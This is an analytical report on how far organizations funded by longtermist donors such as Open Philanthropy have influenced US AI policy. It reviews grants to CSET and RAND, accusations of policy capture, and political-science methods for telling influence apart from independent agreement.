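# How much longtermist-funded organizations have shaped public policy

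## The organizations, their funders and the claim that they captured policy

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future, including by preventing human extinction, is a key moral priority of our time. Many longtermists belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Many effective altruists care mainly about malaria or factory farming. Others came to believe that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, and by the early 2020s donors who agreed were funding research, fellowships and advocacy in Washington.

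Journalists and senators have said since 2023 that these donors steered government policy on AI, and Trump administration officials said the same in 2026. Some of the donors claim part of that influence as an achievement. The donors, organizations and people involved form a loose movement with no leader or spokesperson, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), so identifying who "they" are takes some care.

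### The main organizations

Open Philanthropy is the largest funder of these groups. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). In November 2025 it was renamed Coefficient Giving. By then it had directed more than $4 billion to all its causes since 2014, Coefficient Giving (2025) reported. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, an essay published between Joe Biden's election and his inauguration, places its AI work in a "longtermism-motivated portfolio".

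The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank at Georgetown University that opened in 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy. Almost all its money came from Open Philanthropy, according to the Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023). CSET's spokesperson replied that the center keeps complete discretion over its research and recommendations.

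CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, later worked in the Biden White House and then at RAND, a research institute that has advised the US military since the 1940s. From 2023, Open Philanthropy made a series of gifts to RAND for Matheny to spend as he saw fit. He used the money for projects including a training program in technology policy, a research fund and a center for China studies (Good Ventures, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, 2023). He put a further $6 million from Open Philanthropy into RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center.

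The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays the salaries of technology fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Bordelon wrote that Open Philanthropy "effectively created" Horizon in 2022. Mike Levine, an Open Philanthropy spokesperson, replied that Horizon had started the fellowship as a consultant to the funder until it could set up its own legal entity. He said the funder took no active part in screening, training or placing fellows.

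The Center for AI Safety organized the May 2023 statement in which AI researchers and company heads warned of a risk of extinction from AI. Open Philanthropy had given it $5.2 million in late 2022. The Future of Life Institute is best known for a March 2023 open letter whose signatories asked laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. Open Philanthropy gave it a grant each year from 2015 to 2018 and estimated that less than 35% of each grant supported work on AI governance.

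### Three kinds of tie

Critics who call somebody "linked to effective altruism" can mean any of three things. The person may be affiliated with an organization that the movement's donors founded, or with a much older institution that those donors have funded. Or the person may be an official who shares the movement's beliefs about AI, regardless of who pays their salary.

The choice of definition changes how CSET and RAND are counted. Counting only the bodies that the donors founded includes CSET but excludes RAND, and with it RAND's help in drafting the 2023 US executive order on AI, the episode on which Senator Ted Cruz later built much of his case. Counting every body that has taken the donors' money includes all of RAND, even researchers in distant fields who received none of it. Counting by belief means classifying individuals rather than institutions. CSET's spokesperson pointed out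 that some of its researchers stress the harms AI does today, while Matheny, whom Bordelon called a luminary of the effective altruist community, would count in every post he has held, including at the White House.

Counting organizations by their funding alone produces some odd results. Open Philanthropy's list of grants with an AI governance motive, which runs to 2020, includes the World Economic Forum and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group. The funder wrote at the time that relatively few people in AI governance shared its focus, and that it would fund useful work whether or not the grantee was interested in the most transformative systems. So a grant is weak evidence of what the grantee thinks. A grant can also result from existing trust. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research 2024* cites Matheny's earlier record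 at CSET and in government as a reason for the gift.

Shared belief is the weakest kind of tie between a person and longtermist organizations. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* featured Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had joined the government's AI safety institute, and cited the 50% chance of doom that he reportedly expected once AI reached human level. In a student newspaper investigation, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) alleged that a premeditated campaign was behind a July 2026 open letter in which 1,300 employees of AI laboratories asked the government for a slowdown. As evidence about one organizer, Wang groups a directorship at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, with a 2016 conference talk and an Effective Altruism Forum account. The directorship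 is an institutional tie, but the forum account shows little more than an interest in the subject.

In this report, a longtermist-funded organization is one that receives substantial money from donors who give for longtermist reasons, whatever its staff believe. CSET qualifies, and so does RAND's technology policy work, though not RAND as a whole. Officials who merely share longtermist beliefs do not qualify, because they are part of the government whose independence is in dispute.

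### The rival accounts

Capturing a policy means deliberately steering it away from the public interest and towards one's own. The current claim that this happened to AI policy began with Bordelon's article of October 13, 2023. He reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for fellows in key Senate offices through Horizon, and that a wider network of grantees was pressing Washington to address the extinction risks of future AI. The critics he quoted feared that Congress would neglect existing harms, such as bias and loss of privacy, and adopt licensing rules that suited the largest AI companies.

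The article has good evidence of money and access but little evidence of changed policy. There could hardly have been more at the time, because Biden had not yet signed his executive order and Congress had not acted on the licensing plans. The fear of neglect also needs some qualification. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a scholarly chapter on these donors and groups, Campos and Schiff observe that the separate AI ethics community had unusual success in getting governments' attention, and that government AI strategies very commonly include large sections on ethical questions.

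Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, took the claim further in 2024. A committee letter to the National Science Foundation that July cites Bordelon's article. In the committee's press release *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding*, he treated fellows paid with Moskovitz's money as a case of large technology companies shaping policy from the inside for anti-competitive ends. In September he wrote to Matheny that RAND had apparently had "an outsized role" in drafting the executive order, and that the order captured all six recommendations a RAND official had made to Congress (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

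Cruz also wrongly described Open Philanthropy in that letter as the "charitable arm" of AI companies including Anthropic and OpenAI. Its money comes mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna, and it funded OpenAI rather than the other way around, with a $30 million grant in 2017. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic in 2021.

In September 2026, Trump officials and advisers made a broader charge. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that David Sacks, an adviser to the president, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organizations linked to effective altruism that push for tougher regulation. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, traced the push for AI safety to a "deep-rooted ideology". Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that an outside political adviser wrote, in a memo that circulated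 in the White House, that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline".

These statements share the factual claim that one network produces the demand for AI regulation, but none of them identifies a rule that the network obtained. Public opinion is another source of that demand. A Politico poll that Forlini cites found that 63% of Americans think AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Grantees may have helped form that opinion, since the Center for AI Safety's statement made headlines around the world.

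Funders and grantees describe this influence more favorably. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024) credited Open Philanthropy's early commitment to AI safety with helping to raise awareness of the risks. He made only the weak claim that grantees had "contributed to" the UK's AI Safety Summit and the US executive order. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) listed among the funder's biggest wins that it "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security". The list's housing entry names a New York City reform and a California law on which grantees "led the charge", but its AI entry mentions no laws.

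People in the movement sometimes make stronger claims in conversation. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher attending an effective altruism conference in New York, told AFP that without the pioneers of AI safety "nobody would still today take this issue very seriously", eNCA reported.

Officials say they made up their own minds. When Bordelon asked about Horizon fellows, Senator Richard Blumenthal's office replied that he "makes his own, independent decisions on policy", and Senator Martin Heinrich's office said that he "is the decider". Almost any office would say this, so the replies don't show whether the fellows had influence. Founders Pledge, a philanthropic group, makes a better argument for independent convergence, in which officials or other experts reach the same policy for their own reasons. It cites President Trump's June 2026 order directing the government to evaluate frontier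 models (those at or near the most capable of their time) for cyber capabilities before release, and concludes that sufficiently capable models "force a government response whatever the politics". If that is right, the technology explains a good part of the policy change for which other funders claim credit and Sacks assigns blame.

Other critics think the AI industry, rather than the movement, has captured policy, with the movement's help. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Bordelon that licensing "concentrates existing monopolies", since few firms could meet the terms. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, described Horizon's fellows as the industry's own staff inside Congress. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's elite took up the movement because it justified their hoarding of wealth.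 Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, sees the problem in the ideas themselves, arguing that mainstream debate now treats it as settled that AI will transform everything and that people can only adapt.

The personal ties behind this account are real. When Bordelon wrote, Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, sat on Anthropic's board, and the funder's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president. The shared interest is harder to establish. Moskovitz pledged to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. The companies also disagreed on licensing. OpenAI's Sam Altman urged Congress to adopt it, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

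Levine argued that rules aimed at frontier models impose costs on companies with vast resources and spare everyone else. Whether he is right depends on how a rule defines the models it covers. Rules usually do this with a compute threshold, a number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, such as 10^26. A duty to report training runs above that number falls on a few rich developers, which supports Levine. A duty to obtain a license before starting such a run could also keep new rivals from joining them, which is Raji's worry, so Levine may be right about reporting rules and Raji about licensing rules.

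### What counts as influence

Each of these accounts depends on what policy the government would have made without the group's activity. Influence is the difference between that counterfactual policy and the actual one. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so grants, meetings and matching texts are at best clues to it. Influence is also a weaker charge than capture, since a group can change a policy for the better.

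The precedent that inspired Open Philanthropy's grantmaking shows the difficulty. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on nuclear proliferation. Ash Carter and colleagues wrote its report on the Soviet arsenal, and Carnegie's president arranged for them to present it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Carter stayed afterward to draft a bill with the senators' aides. The resulting Nunn-Lugar Act paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, and by 2013 the program had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

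These events follow four steps: access to the people who decide, a proposal in their hands, its adoption, and a lasting effect. The foundations' grantees reached the last step, and Nunn later spoke of the report's "astounding effect". But a footnote to the funder's essay quotes Carter's own account, written with William Perry, in which the two senators and their staff were already "working on a similar scheme for joint action". Without the foundations, the law might have come later, in a weaker form, or much as it did.

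Claims of influence on AI policy variously concern access, proposals, adoption and lasting effect. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that Open Philanthropy has funded, mentions in its annual report for 2025 a growing number of requests for expert input from companies and governments, which is a form of access. Cruz had questioned the group's role in a letter to the Justice Department in late 2024, and FedScoop reported that GovAI replied that it was "strictly independent". Jeff Alstott of RAND said that by April 2023 he had shared a detailed proposal for licensing with about 40 congressional staffers, but that Congress ended without adopting a licensing plan. The 2023 executive order was adopted, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, so any lasting effect must come from the parts that companies, agencies and later laws kept.

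## How influence is told apart from agreement

Whether a group influenced policymakers or they reached the same view independently, the public record can look the same: a proposal, some meetings, and a policy that resembles the proposal. Political scientists who study lobbying have long faced this problem. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür 2008) sorts their methods into three types. Preference attainment measures how closely a final policy matches what a group asked for. Attributed influence relies on participants' or observers' reports of who had influence. Process tracing reconstructs the steps to a decision and tests each against rival explanations.

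All three have to account for the different ways a group can act. It can lobby officials, campaign to change public opinion, or help decide who the officials are. A large company may not need to do any of this if politicians fear it will invest elsewhere. Opponents lobby as well, so a group that seems to have lost may have prevented something it would have liked even less.

### Comparing the policy with the request

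Researchers measure preference attainment by establishing what each group wanted on an issue, usually through interviews, and then checking how close the final policy came. The simplest version records only whether the group got what it wanted. A better version also records the government's starting position. Dür describes a study of 15 European Commission proposals in which Schneider and Baltz compared a group's ideal policy with the lead ministry's first position and with the final national position. They credited the group with influence if the final position was closer to its ideal than the first.

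The method can detect influence that nobody saw, because a secret conversation should affect the outcome as much as a public one. Researchers can also apply it to many decisions, so errors about single cases may cancel out. Its great weakness is that it tends to credit a group with any outcome the group happened to like, and Dür expects it to overestimate influence. A simple count of wins can also understate influence, because a group that wins on a fifth of its issues looks weak even if those were the only ones it cared about.

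Groups with extreme demands also score badly. In one comparison of the parties that negotiated the 1992 climate convention, the United States was rated as having substantially less influence than the European Union or Japan. Dür suggests that the United States scored low because its position started far from the eventual compromise, regardless of how much it had shifted that compromise. A group that asks for a pause in AI training and gets a reporting requirement would score badly for the same reason, although it might have moved policy further than a group that wanted only reporting.

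Frank Baumgartner and colleagues applied this kind of comparison to 98 US federal issues in a large project that led to the book *Lobbying and Policy Change*. They found the issues by asking randomly chosen lobbyists what they had worked on most recently, then identified the other groups active on each issue and asked about their positions, resources and allies. According to Dür's summary of the early results, a group's financial resources were a weak predictor of success, and business was only slightly more successful than other lobbies. Money may still have an effect, because groups may spend most where the opposition is strongest and so often lose despite big budgets. But the result is evidence against treating a budget as a measure of power, so the size of Open Philanthropy's grants cannot by itself show how much policy they changed.

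Influence is easier to tell apart from agreement in rules made by US federal agencies. An agency normally publishes a proposed rule, invites written public comments and must consider them before issuing the final rule, so researchers can compare the two versions. Alexander Love did this in *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) for 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of the agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they later rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that officials acknowledge comments to make a rule easier to defend in court, while keeping the policy they wanted. If so, a government document that cites a think tank shows little more than that officials knew of its work.

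When agencies change a rule in response to comments, the changes requested are often minor. The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* covers rules with large economic effects and reports changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, and requests to change the substance significantly less often. *DOCKET* (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 comments, each paired with the relevant passages of the proposed and final rules. The final rule adopted a comment's specific phrasing in 13.8% of cases and addressed its concern in the agency's own words in another 15.8%. The agency rejected the suggestion in 35.4%. In the remaining 35.0%, the comment and the rule shared a topic but showed no sign of influence, so a shared topic alone is weak evidence that a comment shaped a rule.

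Other studies disagree about how much comments matter. Tran and colleagues cite work by Susan Webb Yackee and others that found that agencies responded to comments and that businesses had disproportionate influence. They also cite newer computational studies that found at best weak links between commenters' requests and final rules. One of these is Fan and Yao's *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026), which covers 36 rulemakings at the Environmental Protection Agency and 70,075 comments.

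### Asking who had influence

Attributed influence is easier to measure. Researchers ask groups about their own influence or each other's, or they ask well-informed outside observers. Their answers can cover every channel of influence, including private ones that leave no documents, but they reflect perceptions. A group may exaggerate its influence to impress its members, or play it down to avoid provoking opponents. Dür reports that in European trade policy, non-governmental organizations and business lobbyists complained about each other's power. Outside observers lack these motives, but they may repeat common beliefs, such as that big companies are powerful.

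Wei, Ezell and colleagues used this method on the AI industry in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). They held 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024, and did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI models at the time. Each interviewee saw a table of ways industry might influence policy and said which were most relevant. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13 and influence over academic research in 10.

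These counts show that people close to the process see these channels being used, which helps a researcher decide where to look. They do not show which channels had the most effect, since an interviewee who mentions agenda-setting has not said how much it achieved. The table may also have prompted some answers. Because the questions were about industry, the study cannot show whether companies had more influence than longtermist-funded organizations. Wei was a fellow at RAND, which has received money from Open Philanthropy, so the research team had a connection to longtermist-funded organizations.

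Press reports are less direct evidence of how a policy decision was made. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 news articles for 27 "mechanisms" of corporate capture, ranging from lobbying and bribery to hyping technologies, and found 249 instances. Twenty-five of the articles came from a pool the researchers had gathered because the stories concerned capture. The other 75 were a sample of Reuters stories about AI regulation from around the time of three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the hand-gathered articles and 3% of the Reuters sample, so the results depend heavily on how the articles were chosen. The coding also required much judgment. Before two coders discussed their differences and agreed on final labels, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles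 and had none in common for 35.

The study describes the arguments made about AI regulation, the most common being that regulation stifles innovation. It cannot show that any tactic worked, because it counts a company's hype as a mechanism of capture whether or not a policy followed. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish causal effects on regulation. The University of Edinburgh, one of the institutions involved, titled its press summary *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, which is a stronger claim than the paper makes. Researchers who applied the same codebook to longtermist-funded organizations would find plenty of funded research, public campaigns and people moving in and out of government, but they would still not know whether a rule had changed.

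### Following the steps to the decision

Researchers who use process tracing look at what a group wanted, how it tried to get it, whom it reached, how officials responded and whether the group was pleased with the result. Dür cites Maria Green Cowles's 1995 study of the European Round Table of Industrialists and the Single European Act, the 1986 treaty that committed the European Community to a single market. Cowles showed that the industrialists had access to the main decision-makers and that decisions reflected ideas they had launched. Their campaign also coincided with the revival of European integration. These findings suggest influence, but governments that already wanted a single market would also have met the industrialists and welcomed their ideas. To tell influence from agreement, a researcher needs evidence that would differ between the two, such as what officials had drafted before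 they saw the group's text.

Process tracing works best on a few cases that a researcher can study closely, with time to consider rival explanations and ask participants awkward questions. The evidence usually has gaps. If the decisive conversation was private, a strict researcher may conclude that it had no effect, so Dür expects the method to underestimate influence. Groups can also have influence without visibly lobbying. For example, the European Commission probably anticipates the farm lobby's reaction before it proposes any change to agricultural policy, so the lobby can affect the proposal without asking for anything.

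Researchers can also agree on the facts but disagree about whether they amount to influence. One case study found that a forum of oil companies had helped prevent a European compensation fund for oil pollution, as it wanted, but concluded that the forum was not particularly influential because it had affected only technical questions. Dür replies that a group that achieved its aims could well count as highly influential. The same dispute can arise over a technical detail such as a compute threshold.

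Dür recommends combining methods, since one tends to overestimate influence and another to underestimate it. One existing procedure compares a group's own account with those of other participants and with the researcher's reconstruction. He admits that combining methods doesn't settle what to do when they produce different results.

### Weighing a match

One way to combine the evidence is to ask how likely each piece would be if the group had shaped the policy, and how likely if officials had reached it independently. The ratio of those two probabilities multiplies the odds of influence:

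odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence under influence ÷ probability of the evidence under independent convergence)

Suppose a think tank publishes a plan for regulating AI developers and an agency later issues a rule. Before comparing the texts, an observer estimates a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that the think tank shaped the rule. All numbers in this example are invented.

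Both texts require safety testing. This match is 95% likely if the agency used the plan, but it is still 80% likely if the agency did not, because most people who write AI rules think of testing. The match is therefore about 1.2 times as likely if the agency used the plan, which raises the chance of influence from 20% to 23%.

Suppose instead that both texts give developers 19 days to report an accident. An agency that worked from the plan might keep that figure half the time. An agency that set its own deadline would more likely pick 14 or 30 days, and might choose 19 only 2% of the time. The ratio of those two probabilities is 25, so the odds of influence become 6.25 to 1, a probability of 86%.

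But the think tank may have heard the figure from a friendly official. Suppose there is a 20% chance of this if the agency set the deadline by itself, and that the think tank would then certainly repeat the figure. The probability of a match without influence rises from 2% to about 22%, and the chance of influence falls to 37%.

| What the observer knows (invented numbers) | Probability if the group shaped the rule | Probability if officials converged | Ratio | Chance of influence, starting from 20% |
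|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both texts require safety testing | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 23% |
| Both texts set a 19-day deadline | 50% | 2% | 25 | 86% |
| Same deadline, but an official may have leaked it | 50% | 22% | 2.3 | 37% |

The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate. An observer who began at 2% would reach only 34% after the 19-day match, so two people can read the same documents correctly and still disagree. Multiplying the ratios for a long list of matches is a mistake if a shared outlook explains them all, because together they may then be worth little more than one. Many real figures are also less distinctive than 19 days. A round power of ten, such as the 10^26 operations in the 2023 US executive order on AI, has few plausible alternatives, so two parties could more easily choose it independently.

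### Four traps

Anyone who looks only at laws that passed will find groups that campaigned for them, but this doesn't show that the groups caused the laws to pass. In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, Teles and Schmitt (2011) compare the campaign for US health care reform, which succeeded in 2010, with the campaign to limit greenhouse gases through tradable permits, which never reached a vote on the Senate floor. Both had years of preparation, a great deal of money and support from parts of business. They write that the different results may have been "mainly a function of dumb luck". Most campaigns fail, so a fair estimate of a group's influence has to include its defeats, such as the AI proposals that Congress did not adopt. Baumgartner's project avoided counting only successes by letting lobbyists name whatever they had been working on, whether or not it led to a law.

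Reverse causation is harder to detect. A group with good contacts can learn what officials are drafting and then recommend it, perhaps to help its allies or to claim a success. Comparing a published draft with the final policy helps somewhat to rule this out. *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking* uses this design. If a draft ignores an issue, activists raise it and the final policy addresses it, their pressure may have mattered. The study found that pressure worked in some cases and failed in others. But this comparison misses anything that happens before the draft is published. *Ex Parte* (2014), an article on this early stage of US rulemaking, argues that interest groups often have important influence then, both by getting items into proposed rules and by keeping items out. Influence is therefore most plausible during early private contact, but that is also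 when a group is most likely to learn what officials are planning. Dated drafts from the group and the officials are the best way to tell whose text came first.

Donors also tend to choose people who already agree with them. Open Philanthropy gave to RAND partly because of Jason Matheny's record at CSET and in government, and the gift cannot have caused the views he had formed by then. The gift's effect is the difference between what RAND did and what it would have done without the money. It might have done the same work with fewer staff, or with another donor's support. A donor may still change policy without changing anyone's mind, by helping a like-minded person into a government office. Dür notes that some preference-attainment studies miss this channel because they look for officials who changed position.

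Organizations and officials can overstate or understate influence when they report it themselves. Teles and Schmitt observe that many groups present themselves as the decisive force behind a law, although no successful campaign is the work of one organization. Officials often deny that anyone influenced them, as the senators' offices did when Politico asked about Horizon's fellows. A grantee has reason to claim a lot of influence when it writes to its donors and little when a Senate committee is investigating it. Statements against the speaker's interest, such as Ash Carter's account of the Nunn-Lugar Act, deserve more weight.

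Teles and Schmitt conclude that evaluating single advocacy projects is almost impossible. They advise funders to judge either a whole portfolio of grants over a long period or the skill of the advocates, and to accept that this takes trained judgment. The advice is sensible for a donor deciding whom to fund, but it helps less if a citizen wants to know whether that donor changed a particular law. It could also let a funder avoid ever admitting that a grant achieved nothing. A later article in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, which had published their essay, presents their view as one side of a debate about whether objective evidence can settle such questions.

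### The size of the effect

Whether a group had any influence is a separate question from how much it had. The amount is clearest when stated as a change in probability. To use invented numbers again, if a bill had a 30% chance of adoption without a group's campaign and a 45% chance with it, the campaign's effect was 15 percentage points.

If a group's campaign raises a bill's chance of passing from 30% to 45% and the bill passes, the group cannot take full credit for the law. In 100 runs of the same legislative session with the campaign, the bill would pass in 45. Assuming the campaign never caused the bill to fail, it would have passed anyway in 30 of those 45. The chance that the campaign made the difference is therefore 15 in 45, or one-third. If the bill fails, the group still raised its chances by 15 points.

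Several groups can each have a large effect on the same law. If a bill needed both a think tank's draft and a company's consent to pass, both made the difference, and their shares of the credit would add up to more than 100%. Evidence that companies mattered therefore doesn't prove that longtermist-funded organizations did not, or vice versa.

If a policy would have passed anyway, a group's influence is better measured by how much sooner it passed. A group that gets a law adopted in 2026 instead of 2027 has added one year of that law. The effect may last longer if other legislatures copy a definition from the early version. A group can also change a law's content without changing when it passes, for example by raising a threshold so that the law covers fewer companies.

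Estimates like these are rough, and a range is usually more honest than a single figure, but making an estimate requires people to specify how much influence they are claiming. Open Philanthropy's statement that its grantees "contributed to" the 2023 executive order would be true whether their effect was one percentage point or fifty. The White House memo that said effective altruism "built" the pipeline of AI doom implies that there would have been hardly any concern about AI doom without the movement. That is a much larger claim and needs correspondingly better evidence.

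### From influence to capture

Even firm proof of influence does not prove capture. Daniel Carpenter of Harvard University addressed this problem in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, a chapter of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), which he edited with David Moss. Several generations of researchers had relied on correlations between government decisions and private interests. By Carpenter's standard, as Tran and colleagues describe it, a match between a rule and one group's preferences does not by itself establish capture. Carpenter and Moss say their contributors found that capture is often misdiagnosed.

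Wei and colleagues, drawing partly on Carpenter, define capture as an outcome that goes against the public interest and that industry influence brought about. A bad policy that officials devised themselves therefore doesn't count, nor does a good policy that a lobby obtained. For AI, the first condition is contentious. When asked what regulation should achieve for the public, the experts Wei interviewed named 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. Most of the experts did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time. They worried about capture mainly because it could produce weak rules or none, whereas critics of licensing fear strict rules that keep out new competitors. An article in ProMarket names two further obstacles to identifying capture: a lack of agreed measures and a lack of qualified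 people who could apply them without bias.

Tran and colleagues tested one version of the theory, "information capture", in which companies gain control over regulators by supplying large amounts of complex technical material. They collected 2,664 comments of at least two pages, sent in response to 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and counted the sources each comment cited. At equal length, comments from universities, government bodies, trade associations and civil society groups contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate businesses did. Thirty-eight of the 779 commenters, including civil society groups and universities as well as companies, accounted for 55% of all citations to a commenter's own publications.

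This is evidence against the idea that companies swamp regulators with research through public comments. It doesn't show whether regulators paid attention, since many of the 40 consultations had not yet led to a regulation. Companies can also make technical claims without citing anything. The categories are too broad to isolate longtermist-funded organizations. Most of these would count as civil society, but CSET, at Georgetown, would presumably count as a university.

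Scholars developed the theory of regulatory capture to describe industries that want to escape their own regulation or turn it against competitors. Most longtermist-funded organizations sell nothing that an AI law would cover. A critic who accuses them of capture therefore has to say whether they serve their donors' investments in AI companies or their donors' beliefs about extinction, and then show that a policy served that interest at the public's expense. Deborah Raji's objection to licensing could start such an argument.

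## Grants, lobbying budgets and campaign money

Much of the public evidence about longtermist-funded organizations concerns their money. Open Philanthropy publishes its grants, and US law requires lobbyists and campaign groups to report their spending. Critics infer from the size of the grants that the movement must have great influence, while safety advocates point to company budgets and conclude that they are the weaker side.

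### Grants to CSET and RAND

Critics have concentrated on two recipients, CSET and RAND. The table's CSET entries come from Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* and Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*. Most of the RAND entries come from Open Philanthropy's pages on the October 2023 gift and the $6 million gift, and the May 2025 entry comes from Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. The last entry is less certain because it comes from a page in a third-party database, Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* (2026).

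| Recipient | Award date | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | January 2019 | $55 million over five years | Launch of the center |
| CSET | January 2021 | $8 million | General support |
| CSET | August 2021 | $38.92 million over three years | General support |
| RAND | October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training program, graduate school, China center, research fund |
| RAND | 2024 | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
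| RAND | 2024 | $2.5 million | Training program, research fund |
| RAND | After July 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center |
| RAND | May 2025 | $2.5 million | Same uses as in October 2023 |
| RAND | September 2025 | $10 million | AI evaluation and testing |

Published figures for CSET's total funding differ. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) gives $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. The newspaper probably added the founding grant of $55 million to the $42 million increase that CSET announced in August 2021. Good Ventures lists the August award at about $3 million less, but there was also an $8 million award in January. The three awards in the table total $101.9 million, which is consistent with CSET's statement that its total funding now exceeded $100 million.

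The dates matter more than the difference of a few million dollars. Open Philanthropy awarded the money between 2019 and 2021 but meant it to last through 2025, so CSET had about $15 million a year from Open Philanthropy, less than half of the $32 million a year that the Examiner's dates suggest.

CSET reported that the Hewlett Foundation had committed $5 million to it over five years, so Open Philanthropy supplied roughly 95% of the two foundations' combined funding. Open Philanthropy's share of CSET's whole budget was a little lower because Georgetown and a university network also contributed.

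Good Ventures has been RAND's dominant donor but a minor source of its income. Tax filings summarized in Grantable's *The Rand Corporation* record $39.3 million from Good Ventures in 2023 and 2024. (The table shows less because it omits several awards, including one from April 2023.) That was 79% of the grants to RAND that the filings record from 2020 to 2024. But RAND's revenue is roughly $400 million a year, mainly from government contracts, so Good Ventures supplied only about 5% of its income in those two years. Its share of funding for the technology policy work that the gifts paid for was presumably far higher.

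Judging by these shares, CSET would probably not have opened in 2019 without Open Philanthropy's money, or would have been much smaller. RAND would have carried on with less work on AI.

### Gifts at the discretion of RAND's president

Open Philanthropy gave most of the RAND money "to be spent at the discretion of" Jason Matheny. Government clients commission much of RAND's research. Matheny could use these gifts to start work that no client had requested, such as the China center, or to train people instead of writing reports.

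These terms formally give a donor less control than an ordinary project grant, in which the funder approves a research plan, so the wording is poor evidence that Open Philanthropy dictated RAND's conclusions. A donor can still exert control by choosing whom to trust and whether to give again. Open Philanthropy made at least five gifts on these terms from October 2023 onward, so Matheny had reason to keep its confidence.

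CSET's funding after Matheny left is a partial test of how much Open Philanthropy's trust in the center depended on him. In 2019 Open Philanthropy wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. He moved to the White House in March 2021, and that August the funder awarded CSET $38.92 million, evidently satisfied with the center under his successor, Dewey Murdick. The Hoya's *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025* quotes Murdick as saying that the money validated "positive policy outcomes", but does not specify which outcomes he meant. He also said the grant gave researchers more freedom to choose their problems.

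Open Philanthropy hoped officials would come to share its view that national security policymakers cared too much about technological superiority and too little about accidents and arms races. But it listed "premature regulatory attention" to AI among the risks of CSET's founding grant, because it feared that regulating AI then might do harm. This counts against the idea that Moskovitz and Tuna set up CSET to obtain AI regulation, whatever Open Philanthropy came to want later.

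### Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic

The Examiner suggested a financial motive. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021. Around that time, Matheny joined the Biden White House, where he hired Ben Buchanan, also from CSET. Buchanan helped design limits on chip exports to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep them. The newspaper reported that some people see a conflict of interest in this arrangement.

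The order of events weakens the charge. Open Philanthropy founded CSET two years before the funding round, so the investment cannot explain the founding grant. Anthropic's letter came after the limits, and companies often support rules they did nothing to bring about. The Examiner itself conceded that the two men's ties to CSET do not mean the center or its donors dictated their views. Buchanan replied that he had followed all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

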